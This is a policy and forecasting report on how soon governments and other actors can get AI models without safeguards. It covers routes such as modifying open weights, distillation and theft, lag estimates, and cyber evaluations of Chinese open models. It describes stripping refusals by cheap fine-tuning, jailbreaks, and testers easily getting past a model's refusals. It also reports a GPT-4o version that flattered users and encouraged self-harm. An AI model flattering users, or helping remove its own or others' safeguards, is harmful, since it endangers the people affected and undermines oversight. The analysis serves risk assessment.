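# How fast governments and others can get AI models without safeguards

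## The question, and the routes to a model without safeguards

Companies that sell access to large AI models train them to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, and ban customers who break the rules. These limits are called safeguards. A safeguard-free model is one whose holder can use all of its abilities without refusals, filters or outside monitoring. Intelligence services, armed forces and criminals all have reasons to want one. The forecasting question is how many national governments will be able to build such a model, or strip the safeguards from an existing one, by the end of 2029, and how quickly the same know-how will reach people who act independently of any government.

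### Three questions under one name

Much depends on how able the model has to be.

If quality doesn't matter, many governments can get a model without safeguards today with little more than a download. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have published open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Other people have already put versions online that no longer refuse requests.

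A government can probably get a model without safeguards that is as capable as the frontier (the most capable models in existence) was a year ago, as long as some developer keeps publishing the weights of strong models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, estimated that the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models. Publication has become less certain since then. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek now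 says that it may stop publishing models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety.

Very few governments could get a frontier model without safeguards today, and those few have a frontier developer in their own country. The American developer Anthropic, for instance, offers Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

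So one person can say that every government already has this technology, another that only two or three will have it this decade, and both can be right because they are answering different questions.

### What a download contains

A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the long first stage, a developer adjusts the weights while the model processes trillions of words and word fragments. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further, on a much smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add a skill. Developers use it, among other things, to teach models to refuse certain requests. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights.

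These steps differ greatly in cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment in which researchers reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model now long out of date, for under $200 of computing. Newer and larger models cost more to alter, but still much less than they cost to develop, because creating a model's abilities takes a long and expensive training run, and refusal is a thin layer on top of them.

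Not every safeguard sits in the file, and this decides what survives a download.

| Layer | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material left out of pre-training | In the weights, as a gap in what the model knows | Stays, though the holder can try to fill the gap |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Travel with the file, but the holder can remove them |
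| Filters on inputs and outputs | In separate software around the model | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run them |
| Customer checks and monitoring | On the developer's servers | Gone |
| Bans, corrections, withdrawal of the model | In the developer's control of access | Gone for every copy already made |

The last two rows apply only while the developer hosts the model. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. They also use two OpenAI models to illustrate the power to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, its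 open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 industry letter in favour of publishing weights, also accepts that the original developer can't control weights once they are released.

Monitoring matters just as much. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company could find, ban and report those accounts because Claude runs on systems it oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Nobody can do this when a user runs a downloaded model on private hardware. A licence is a poor substitute for monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes the allegation that Chinese military users worked with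 Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data (the top row of the table) makes the model less able, whereas the other safeguards restrict the use of abilities it already has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, regard it as one of the most durable defences available, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. They add that it does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied with the request. Casper and colleagues are more guarded about the evidence, noting that filtering has worked well against knowledge of biological threats in several studies but that one attempt on gpt-oss did little. A government could therefore remove every refusal from a downloaded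 model, so that it fully counts as safeguard-free, and still find it poor at the one task the government cared about. Whether that will happen with the new Chinese releases depends on how the developers weakened them. If a model has the skill and was only trained not to show it, further training may well bring it out again.

Users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models. They get past refusals with cleverly written requests ("jailbreaks"), and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a closed model's refusals through the developer's paid fine-tuning service. Neither method produces a model without safeguards, because the developer can still see the traffic, fix the fault and close the account.

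A developer can also cut off all its customers at once. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This gives a foreign defence ministry a reason to want its own copy of a model's weights, even if it doesn't object to any of the model's refusals.

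### Five routes

A government can get a model without safeguards by five routes. Published figures exist for only some of what the routes require, so most of these entries are rough.

1. Train one from scratch: hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, a very large cluster of advanced chips, a research team of a kind that few countries have, and years if the team and the cluster do not exist yet.
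2. Modify an open-weight model: from hundreds of dollars upwards, one server for a small model and a good deal more for the largest, a few competent engineers, days or weeks.
3. Distil a closed model: the price of a great many queries, a decent base model and the chips to train it, a skilled machine-learning team, months.
4. Steal the weights: modest money by a state's standards, chips only to run the result, a first-rate espionage or hacking service, and a length of time that nobody can plan.
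5. Obtain a less restricted version from the developer: a contract or a legal order, no chips if the developer goes on hosting, officials and lawyers more than engineers, weeks or months.

A government that modifies a downloaded model can never get more than the best model somebody has chosen to publish. A distilled copy starts out less capable than the model it imitates, and its maker has to develop the missing capabilities. Only theft or a cooperative developer can give a government a current frontier model without paying to build one, and both are hard to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Few governments have jurisdiction over a frontier developer. If the developer relaxes the refusals but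 keeps the model on its own servers, it can still monitor how the government uses the model, so only a copy on the government's own machines is strictly free of safeguards.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 139 such projects in 56 jurisdictions, of which 50 are language models. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose how they build, 17 build from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, and 4 do both. These figures show that a fair number of states already employ people who retrain downloaded models, and the modifying route requires largely the same skills. They don't show that any of these governments wants to remove safeguards.

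Some users may not need even those skills. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. They argue that what passes between the tiers matters more than any single tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. The largest models still need powerful hardware, so for now only well-resourced users can run the best of them. This may be a major obstacle for a lone criminal, but not for a government with a data centre.

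### How far behind, and counted from when

The usual measure of the spread of an ability is the capability lag. For a level of ability $c$, it is the date at which a follower reaches that level minus the date at which the frontier reached it:

$$L(c) = t_{\text{follower}}(c) - t_{\text{frontier}}(c)$$

The follower can be a country, a company or the best open-weight model available. A lag is specific to an ability, so the same follower may be four months behind in programming and two years behind in biology. A single figure for "the gap" is an average over the abilities tested.

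The length of the lag depends on which dates are used. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 February, announces it and gives it to a few partners on 1 April, and opens it to all customers on 1 August. A rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model on 1 December. The lag is ten months if counted from the end of training, eight from the announcement, and four from general release. The end date can vary too. If the rival finished training on 1 October, its home government could in principle have had the model then, only two months after the original's general release.

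The right starting point depends on who is asking. Someone who wants to know how long one state could hold an advantage over others should count from the end of training, a date that developers often keep to themselves. A hospital that has to repair its software before attackers get the same tool should count from when defenders can use the model, or at least know that it exists. Counting from general release also fails if a developer only ever gives the model to selected partners, because an open-weight rival can then match it before the count has started.

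If the lag, however measured, stays the same for years, followers will still gain capabilities as the frontier advances. With a lag of twelve months, they will have by the end of 2029 everything that the best models can do at the end of 2028. With a lag of two years, they will have what the best models could do at the end of 2027. To keep followers below some dangerous level for good, the lag would have to grow by a month every month, which means that followers would have to stop advancing.

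But training is getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, for example from $100 million to $100,000. The estimate extrapolates from trends at the time, and Kembery warns that there may be a limit to how far models can be shrunk. Even if costs fell much more slowly, more buyers could afford a given level of ability each year.

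One developer's caution does little to change this if another publishes. *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations report by Özcan and colleagues, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the risk that worried Anthropic, so the comparison is loose. But when an ability becomes downloadable depends on the least cautious developer capable of producing it, which is why it would matter if the Chinese firms all held back at once.

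All of this concerns what a state could do, not what it wants to do, and evidence of one is poor evidence of the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The same must be true of many ministries, which want a model to draft letters in the national language and would be embarrassed if it explained how to make nerve gas. Tse and colleagues also assess what a model enables separately from who might use it. Many more governments will therefore be able to have a safeguard-free model by 2029 than will set out to get one. Some may also get part of the way there by accident, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

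## How long others take to match a leading model, from GPT-3 to 2026

### Who reproduced GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020 and did not release the weights. Ben Cottier traced who caught up, and how, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies finished at the end of 2022. The AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, which was about as good as GPT-3 and the first successful attempt to replicate it. Researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of people could get a copy that way. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried to replicate GPT-3, without success.

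A rival with its own chips and staff needed seven months to match GPT-3, while other people waited 23 months for a copy, OPT-175B. Even 23 months is a generous figure, because OPT-175B only just met Cottier's threshold for "equally good", with accuracy about 2% worse than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later commented that he would probably no longer class it as a successful replication. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, he was 90% confident there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download without requesting access.

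Outsiders could see the seven-month gap only in hindsight, because DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish a paper about it until December 2021. During that year, they would have thought OpenAI was further ahead than it was. Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and OpenAI four months sooner. He thinks both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

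He estimates that the computing for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, he puts the totals at about $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and some came from methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

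Cottier found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building such a model, followed by expertise. He estimated that the typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. A larger computing budget could also make up for a lack of skill. On a computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could make more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. A government that has chips but few experts is in a similar position to the developer with $10 million.

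Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thinks they didn't know how useful such a large model would be until they saw GPT-3. He believes publicity about GPT-3's capabilities sped up diffusion more than anything else did. A developer that demonstrates a new ability may therefore shorten its own lead, even if it publishes nothing about how it trained the model.

States took part mainly as sponsors and partners. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no academic group, very small company, independent collective or state laboratory had built a publicly known model of this kind on its own. French state research agencies paid more than $3 million towards the computing for BLOOM, but the company Hugging Face did most of the development. Tsinghua University in Beijing built GLM-130B with the start-up Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. State laboratories may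 have been able to build such a model alone, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that they could not. Cottier warns that many of his estimates span an order of magnitude and that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field.

Running a finished model was far easier than building one. Cottier estimated that one copy of BLOOM could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing, and that one very good computer science graduate could set it up within three months.

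### Why cheaper training helps the leader too

Since OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3 two years later, one might expect followers to close the gap eventually. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why falling costs don't have to bring followers any closer to the front. In their model, the performance $p$ of an AI system depends on the money $i$ that its developer spends on computing:

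$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. Both improvements have an access effect, where a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can afford it, and a performance effect, where a given budget buys a better model. The leader benefits from the performance effect too, so it usually has a better model by the time a smaller developer matches its old one.

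Pilz and colleagues don't put a number on the lag, but a simple version of their model gives one. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor $r$ every year, that everyone has the same methods, and that both sides keep their spending constant. The follower then reaches the leader's old level after this many years:

$$L = \frac{\log(i_{\text{leader}}/i_{\text{follower}})}{\log r}$$

They cite estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halves every nine months. Together these make $r$ about 3.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then stay a little under two years behind if neither budget changed. For a follower with a seventh of the budget, roughly OPT-175B's position, the formula gives 18 months, not far from the actual 23 months.

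However, the largest investors had been doubling their spending on training about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues. This adds roughly three months each year to the lag of a follower with a flat budget. The leaders also stopped publishing many of their methods, so followers no longer get every efficiency gain at the same time as the leaders.

The lag shrinks if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can now be far ahead at that task. Some dangerous abilities may work similarly. If a model is already good enough to break into a certain kind of system, a better model adds little at that task, and a government that reaches the same level a year later can then do it almost as well as the leader.

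The simple formula also assumes that every developer trains its own model from scratch. Pilz and colleagues point out that published weights, paid access to hosted models and espionage let people avoid the cost of training. The recent measurements suggest that followers get a lot of outside help.

### Three months, four months or eight

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, has estimated several times how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Its 2024 estimate was 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI calculated these figures in different ways, so they don't show that the lag fell sharply and then began to grow again.

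The 2024 range covers separate benchmarks. Both later figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch took the levels on the index that both closed and open models had reached and averaged how long open models took to match each one. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Levels that no open model had reached yet didn't count, so the estimate may leave out some of the longest lags. The lag also varied a lot within the period. For a while, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

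Epoch's May 2026 estimate is an average of daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available, found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better, and counted the days since then. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The window is only five months long, so one or two releases can move the average. Four months is also well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

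Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs of the data, so it can qualify with a somewhat lower score than the leading model. If Epoch required a higher score, the average lag would be six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, on 7 August 2025, and Google overtook it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score on 20 April 2026. Epoch's day-by-day method counts from the date when the frontier passed a level, which gives a lag of about five months here. The definition of capability lag given earlier counts from the date when the frontier first reached that level, which gives eight and a half months. A ministry needs the longer count if it wants to know how soon it can run a model as capable as a newly released one on its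 own machines.

The counting rule probably explains part of the disagreement between Epoch and the US government's testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch reported a gap of four months for the same spring. CAISI also uses its own set of tests, so the counting rule can't explain all of the difference. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

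Even eight months is shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 against GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months, a saving of that size would take more than two and a half years. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the nine-month rate comes from image recognition, so language models may have improved faster. But only very large errors would explain the whole difference. Chinese developers could also build on published methods and one another's weights, and perhaps on the outputs of the closed models they were trying to match.

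The lag between China and the United States can differ from these figures, because a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. In the spring of 2026 this made little difference. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through hosted access, scored 149, below the downloadable Kimi K2.6 at 152. Alibaba has more recently decided not to release its flagship's weights, which could make the two lags diverge.

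People without a data centre wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. This lag is more relevant to a lone user who wants to run a model privately.

### The British cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the gap in cyber skills only. AISI tested the two open-weight models that seemed most likely to lead in those skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared them with older closed models.

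One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography, finding vulnerabilities and attacking websites. AISI judged 18 solvable by a technical person with little security experience, 25 by an apprentice, 19 by a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 only by an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in each attempt.

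The other part used simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
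| Equal on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | None given; below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is 7 months older |
| Cost of one 100-million-token run | about $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per task, where both models compared always succeeded | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude Opus models. All these costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

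AISI concluded that the leading open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025. The upper end of the new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that wasn't itself at the cyber frontier, so it must trail by more than seven months there. On the narrow tasks, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

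The gap may be narrowing, but the evidence comes from only two models, and the old and new ranges overlap. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. When a model stalls partway, as GLM-5.2 did after keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, the result doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

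V4-Pro refused a few tasks during testing, but AISI got past the refusals with little effort. So in cyber, the time others take to match a leading model's ability is close to the whole delay before someone can use that ability without safeguards.

Other cyber measurements show similar lags. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can do, and puts Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI built a cyber version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. On 16 October 2026, it reported that the best open-weight model on this index, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

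Epoch's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the lag didn't necessarily grow between July and October, because the tests and the open models were different and the frontier had jumped. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capabilities. Followers that keep improving at the old rate need about seven extra months to match a jump like that. AISI's comparison went only as far as the closed models of February 2026, and AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the later jumps.

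### Kimi K3, first and last at once

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text in general. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

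AISI and CAISI tested the model together that month, before Moonshot released the weights, and got very different results. One of their tests was ExploitBench, where the most severe outcome is the model running code of its choice on the target. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. K3 did complete a simulated network attack, though, and TechInformed reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

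The Decoder nevertheless judged that the results, zero against 20, fit AISI's pattern of four to seven months. The lag is measured in time, and leading models had gained much of this ability quickly, so a short lag could leave a large gap in scores. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. K3 appeared three months later, so a model four to seven months behind would not be expected to have these abilities yet. It would be a mistake to read "zero out of 41" as lasting safety, or to take a coding leaderboard as evidence that the lead has disappeared.

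### Where the measurements can mislead

Developers know the public benchmarks and can train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because they are tuned more heavily for the public ones. Epoch's four-month average may therefore be too low. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Kimi K3 is roughly what one would expect from a Chinese model of its size, once one corrects for its unusually good benchmark results. A preliminary, unofficial score put it exactly on the Chinese trend line of Epoch's index. Tests that an institute builds for itself are harder to tune for, which is a reason to give AISI's figures more weight than a leaderboard.

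Weak elicitation has the opposite effect and makes open models look less capable than they are. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model with good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when GPT-5.3-Codex was given ten million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from about 3 hours of expert work to more than 10. That was a closed model, so extra computing can help closed models as well as open ones. But the owner of a downloaded model can also retrain it for one purpose, and at AISI's prices, about 70 runs of V4-Pro cost as much as one Claude run. The extra runs will probably not help if V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step.

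Unreleased models make the measured lag too short, because Epoch can only score closed models that have enough public results. Developers may withhold their best models for safety or competitive reasons, as happened with Gopher for a year. This matters a good deal for estimating how far American developers are ahead of everyone else, but less to a foreign government waiting for a model it can download, because a hidden model doesn't change when that government gets the abilities of a public one.

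These figures can't be assumed to hold for biology. AISI states that its cyber results can't be used to infer other capabilities, and there are good reasons to think the lags differ. A computer can check at once whether an exploit works, so a developer can cheaply train a model on thousands of such problems. Checking an answer in biology often takes laboratory work. Developers may also have filtered hazardous biology out of an open model's training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, but that doesn't show how good the model's answers are.

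The lag could also be much shorter in biology than in cyber, because some of the relevant tools aren't large language models. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They warn that such specialised biological models could help someone develop weapons without much computing power. A state with good biologists and a modest cluster could train one without waiting for anybody to publish a frontier model.

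## GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview: a forecast of diffusion tested within a year

### What Anthropic held back in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

The company was worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws as well as find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model could turn a flaw into a usable piece of an attack and then join several pieces into a complete one. Browsers and operating systems have layers of protection, so a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a machine, and few people can link several. Cheng and colleagues call the model's ability to do this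 a step change from earlier models and one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities to reach many other models eventually and wanted defenders to have a head start, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reportedly thought rivals would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, which meant some time between October 2026 and April 2027.

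The Glasswing partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. It is hard to say how much safer this made anyone, because attackers can still exploit a known flaw until the maker repairs it and users install the repair, and some of the 10,000 would have been found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests.

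If "rivals" included other American companies, the forecast was wrong almost at once, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in cyber ability the same month. By late June OpenAI had a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Axios reported was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. A foreign government that wanted to run such a model on its own machines still had to wait for somebody to publish one.

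### Counting the months to GLM-5.3

In June 2026, few people expected that to happen in the summer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month, the news site LatestLY reported in a headline that the company was aiming for Mythos-class ability by early 2027, and quoted a social media user who guessed that a Chinese equivalent might come in November or December.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of further testing, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training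 remains in a downloaded copy of the model.

Z.ai also argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence, which a few closed-model companies would otherwise control. The argument has some force, since most software makers would never have become Glasswing partners. It also serves Z.ai's commercial interests, because the company wins users by publishing its models' weights.

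Later reports agree that Z.ai released the model in August after a two-week delay. Counting from 14 August, that puts the release of the weights on 28 August or within a few days of it. The length of the lag depends on which starting date is used.

| The clock starts when Anthropic... | Lag to Z.ai's announcement (14 August) | Lag to the weights (about 28 August) |
|---|---|---|
| finished training Mythos Preview | more than 129 days | more than 143 days |
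| announced it on 7 April | 129 days, or 4 months and 1 week | 143 days, or 4 months and 3 weeks |
| opened it to all customers | none, because Anthropic had not done so | none |

The first row has no exact figure because Anthropic had tested the model internally for some time before April. If Anthropic had already had the finished model for two months by then, the true lead was closer to seven months than to five. For defenders outside Glasswing, the useful lead was zero or less, because GLM-5.3 was the first of the two models they could use.

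If Anthropic's reported forecast is counted from the Mythos announcement, a downloadable model arrived more than a month before the earliest date forecast. Adding the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July to the announcement date would have predicted a match between August and November. An open model did repeat the April jump within that period, at least in building exploits, although AISI had doubted whether open models would.

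Z.ai did this without training a new model from scratch. *GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5 team's description of the model on the download site Hugging Face, states that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. The two models were announced about two months apart. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks, though the team makes its cyber ability sound rather accidental, calling it emergent in a heading and writing that it "developed faster than we expected".

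The most important fact about GLM-5.3 for the forecast may be that anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had most of what Z.ai started from. A government with a good machine-learning team and enough chips could in principle have done the same training in secret, without releasing the model. This would still be demanding, because the team would need many suitable practice tasks and the knowledge of how to train on them, but it would cost far less than building a frontier model.

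### How close the two models are

Z.ai's own figures are mixed. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, ExploitGym tests whether it can build working exploits, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets toward a complete exploit.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, share of 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
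| ExploitGym, successes in 869 tasks, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average progress on 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

Z.ai labels the third model Fable 5, while Reuters gives the same figures for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model of the same generation. GLM-5.3 won on CyberGym by about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. On ExploitGym it succeeded about half as often as the Anthropic model. Z.ai had an obvious interest in a flattering comparison, and Reuters noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the figures. But Z.ai also published the two benchmarks on which its model lost, which it could have left out if it only wanted to flatter itself.

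Later tests by others support the claimed improvement over GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information-technology agency, reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Japan has less at stake in the result than the United States or China.

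CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Four months before the August announcement is the middle of April, just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. In July, CAISI had given a score of 32% to Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model it had tested before. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also decides on export licences for American models, so it has an interest in the result. It isn't obvious which result would suit the department better, because a small gap is an argument for stricter controls and a large one suggests that existing controls work.

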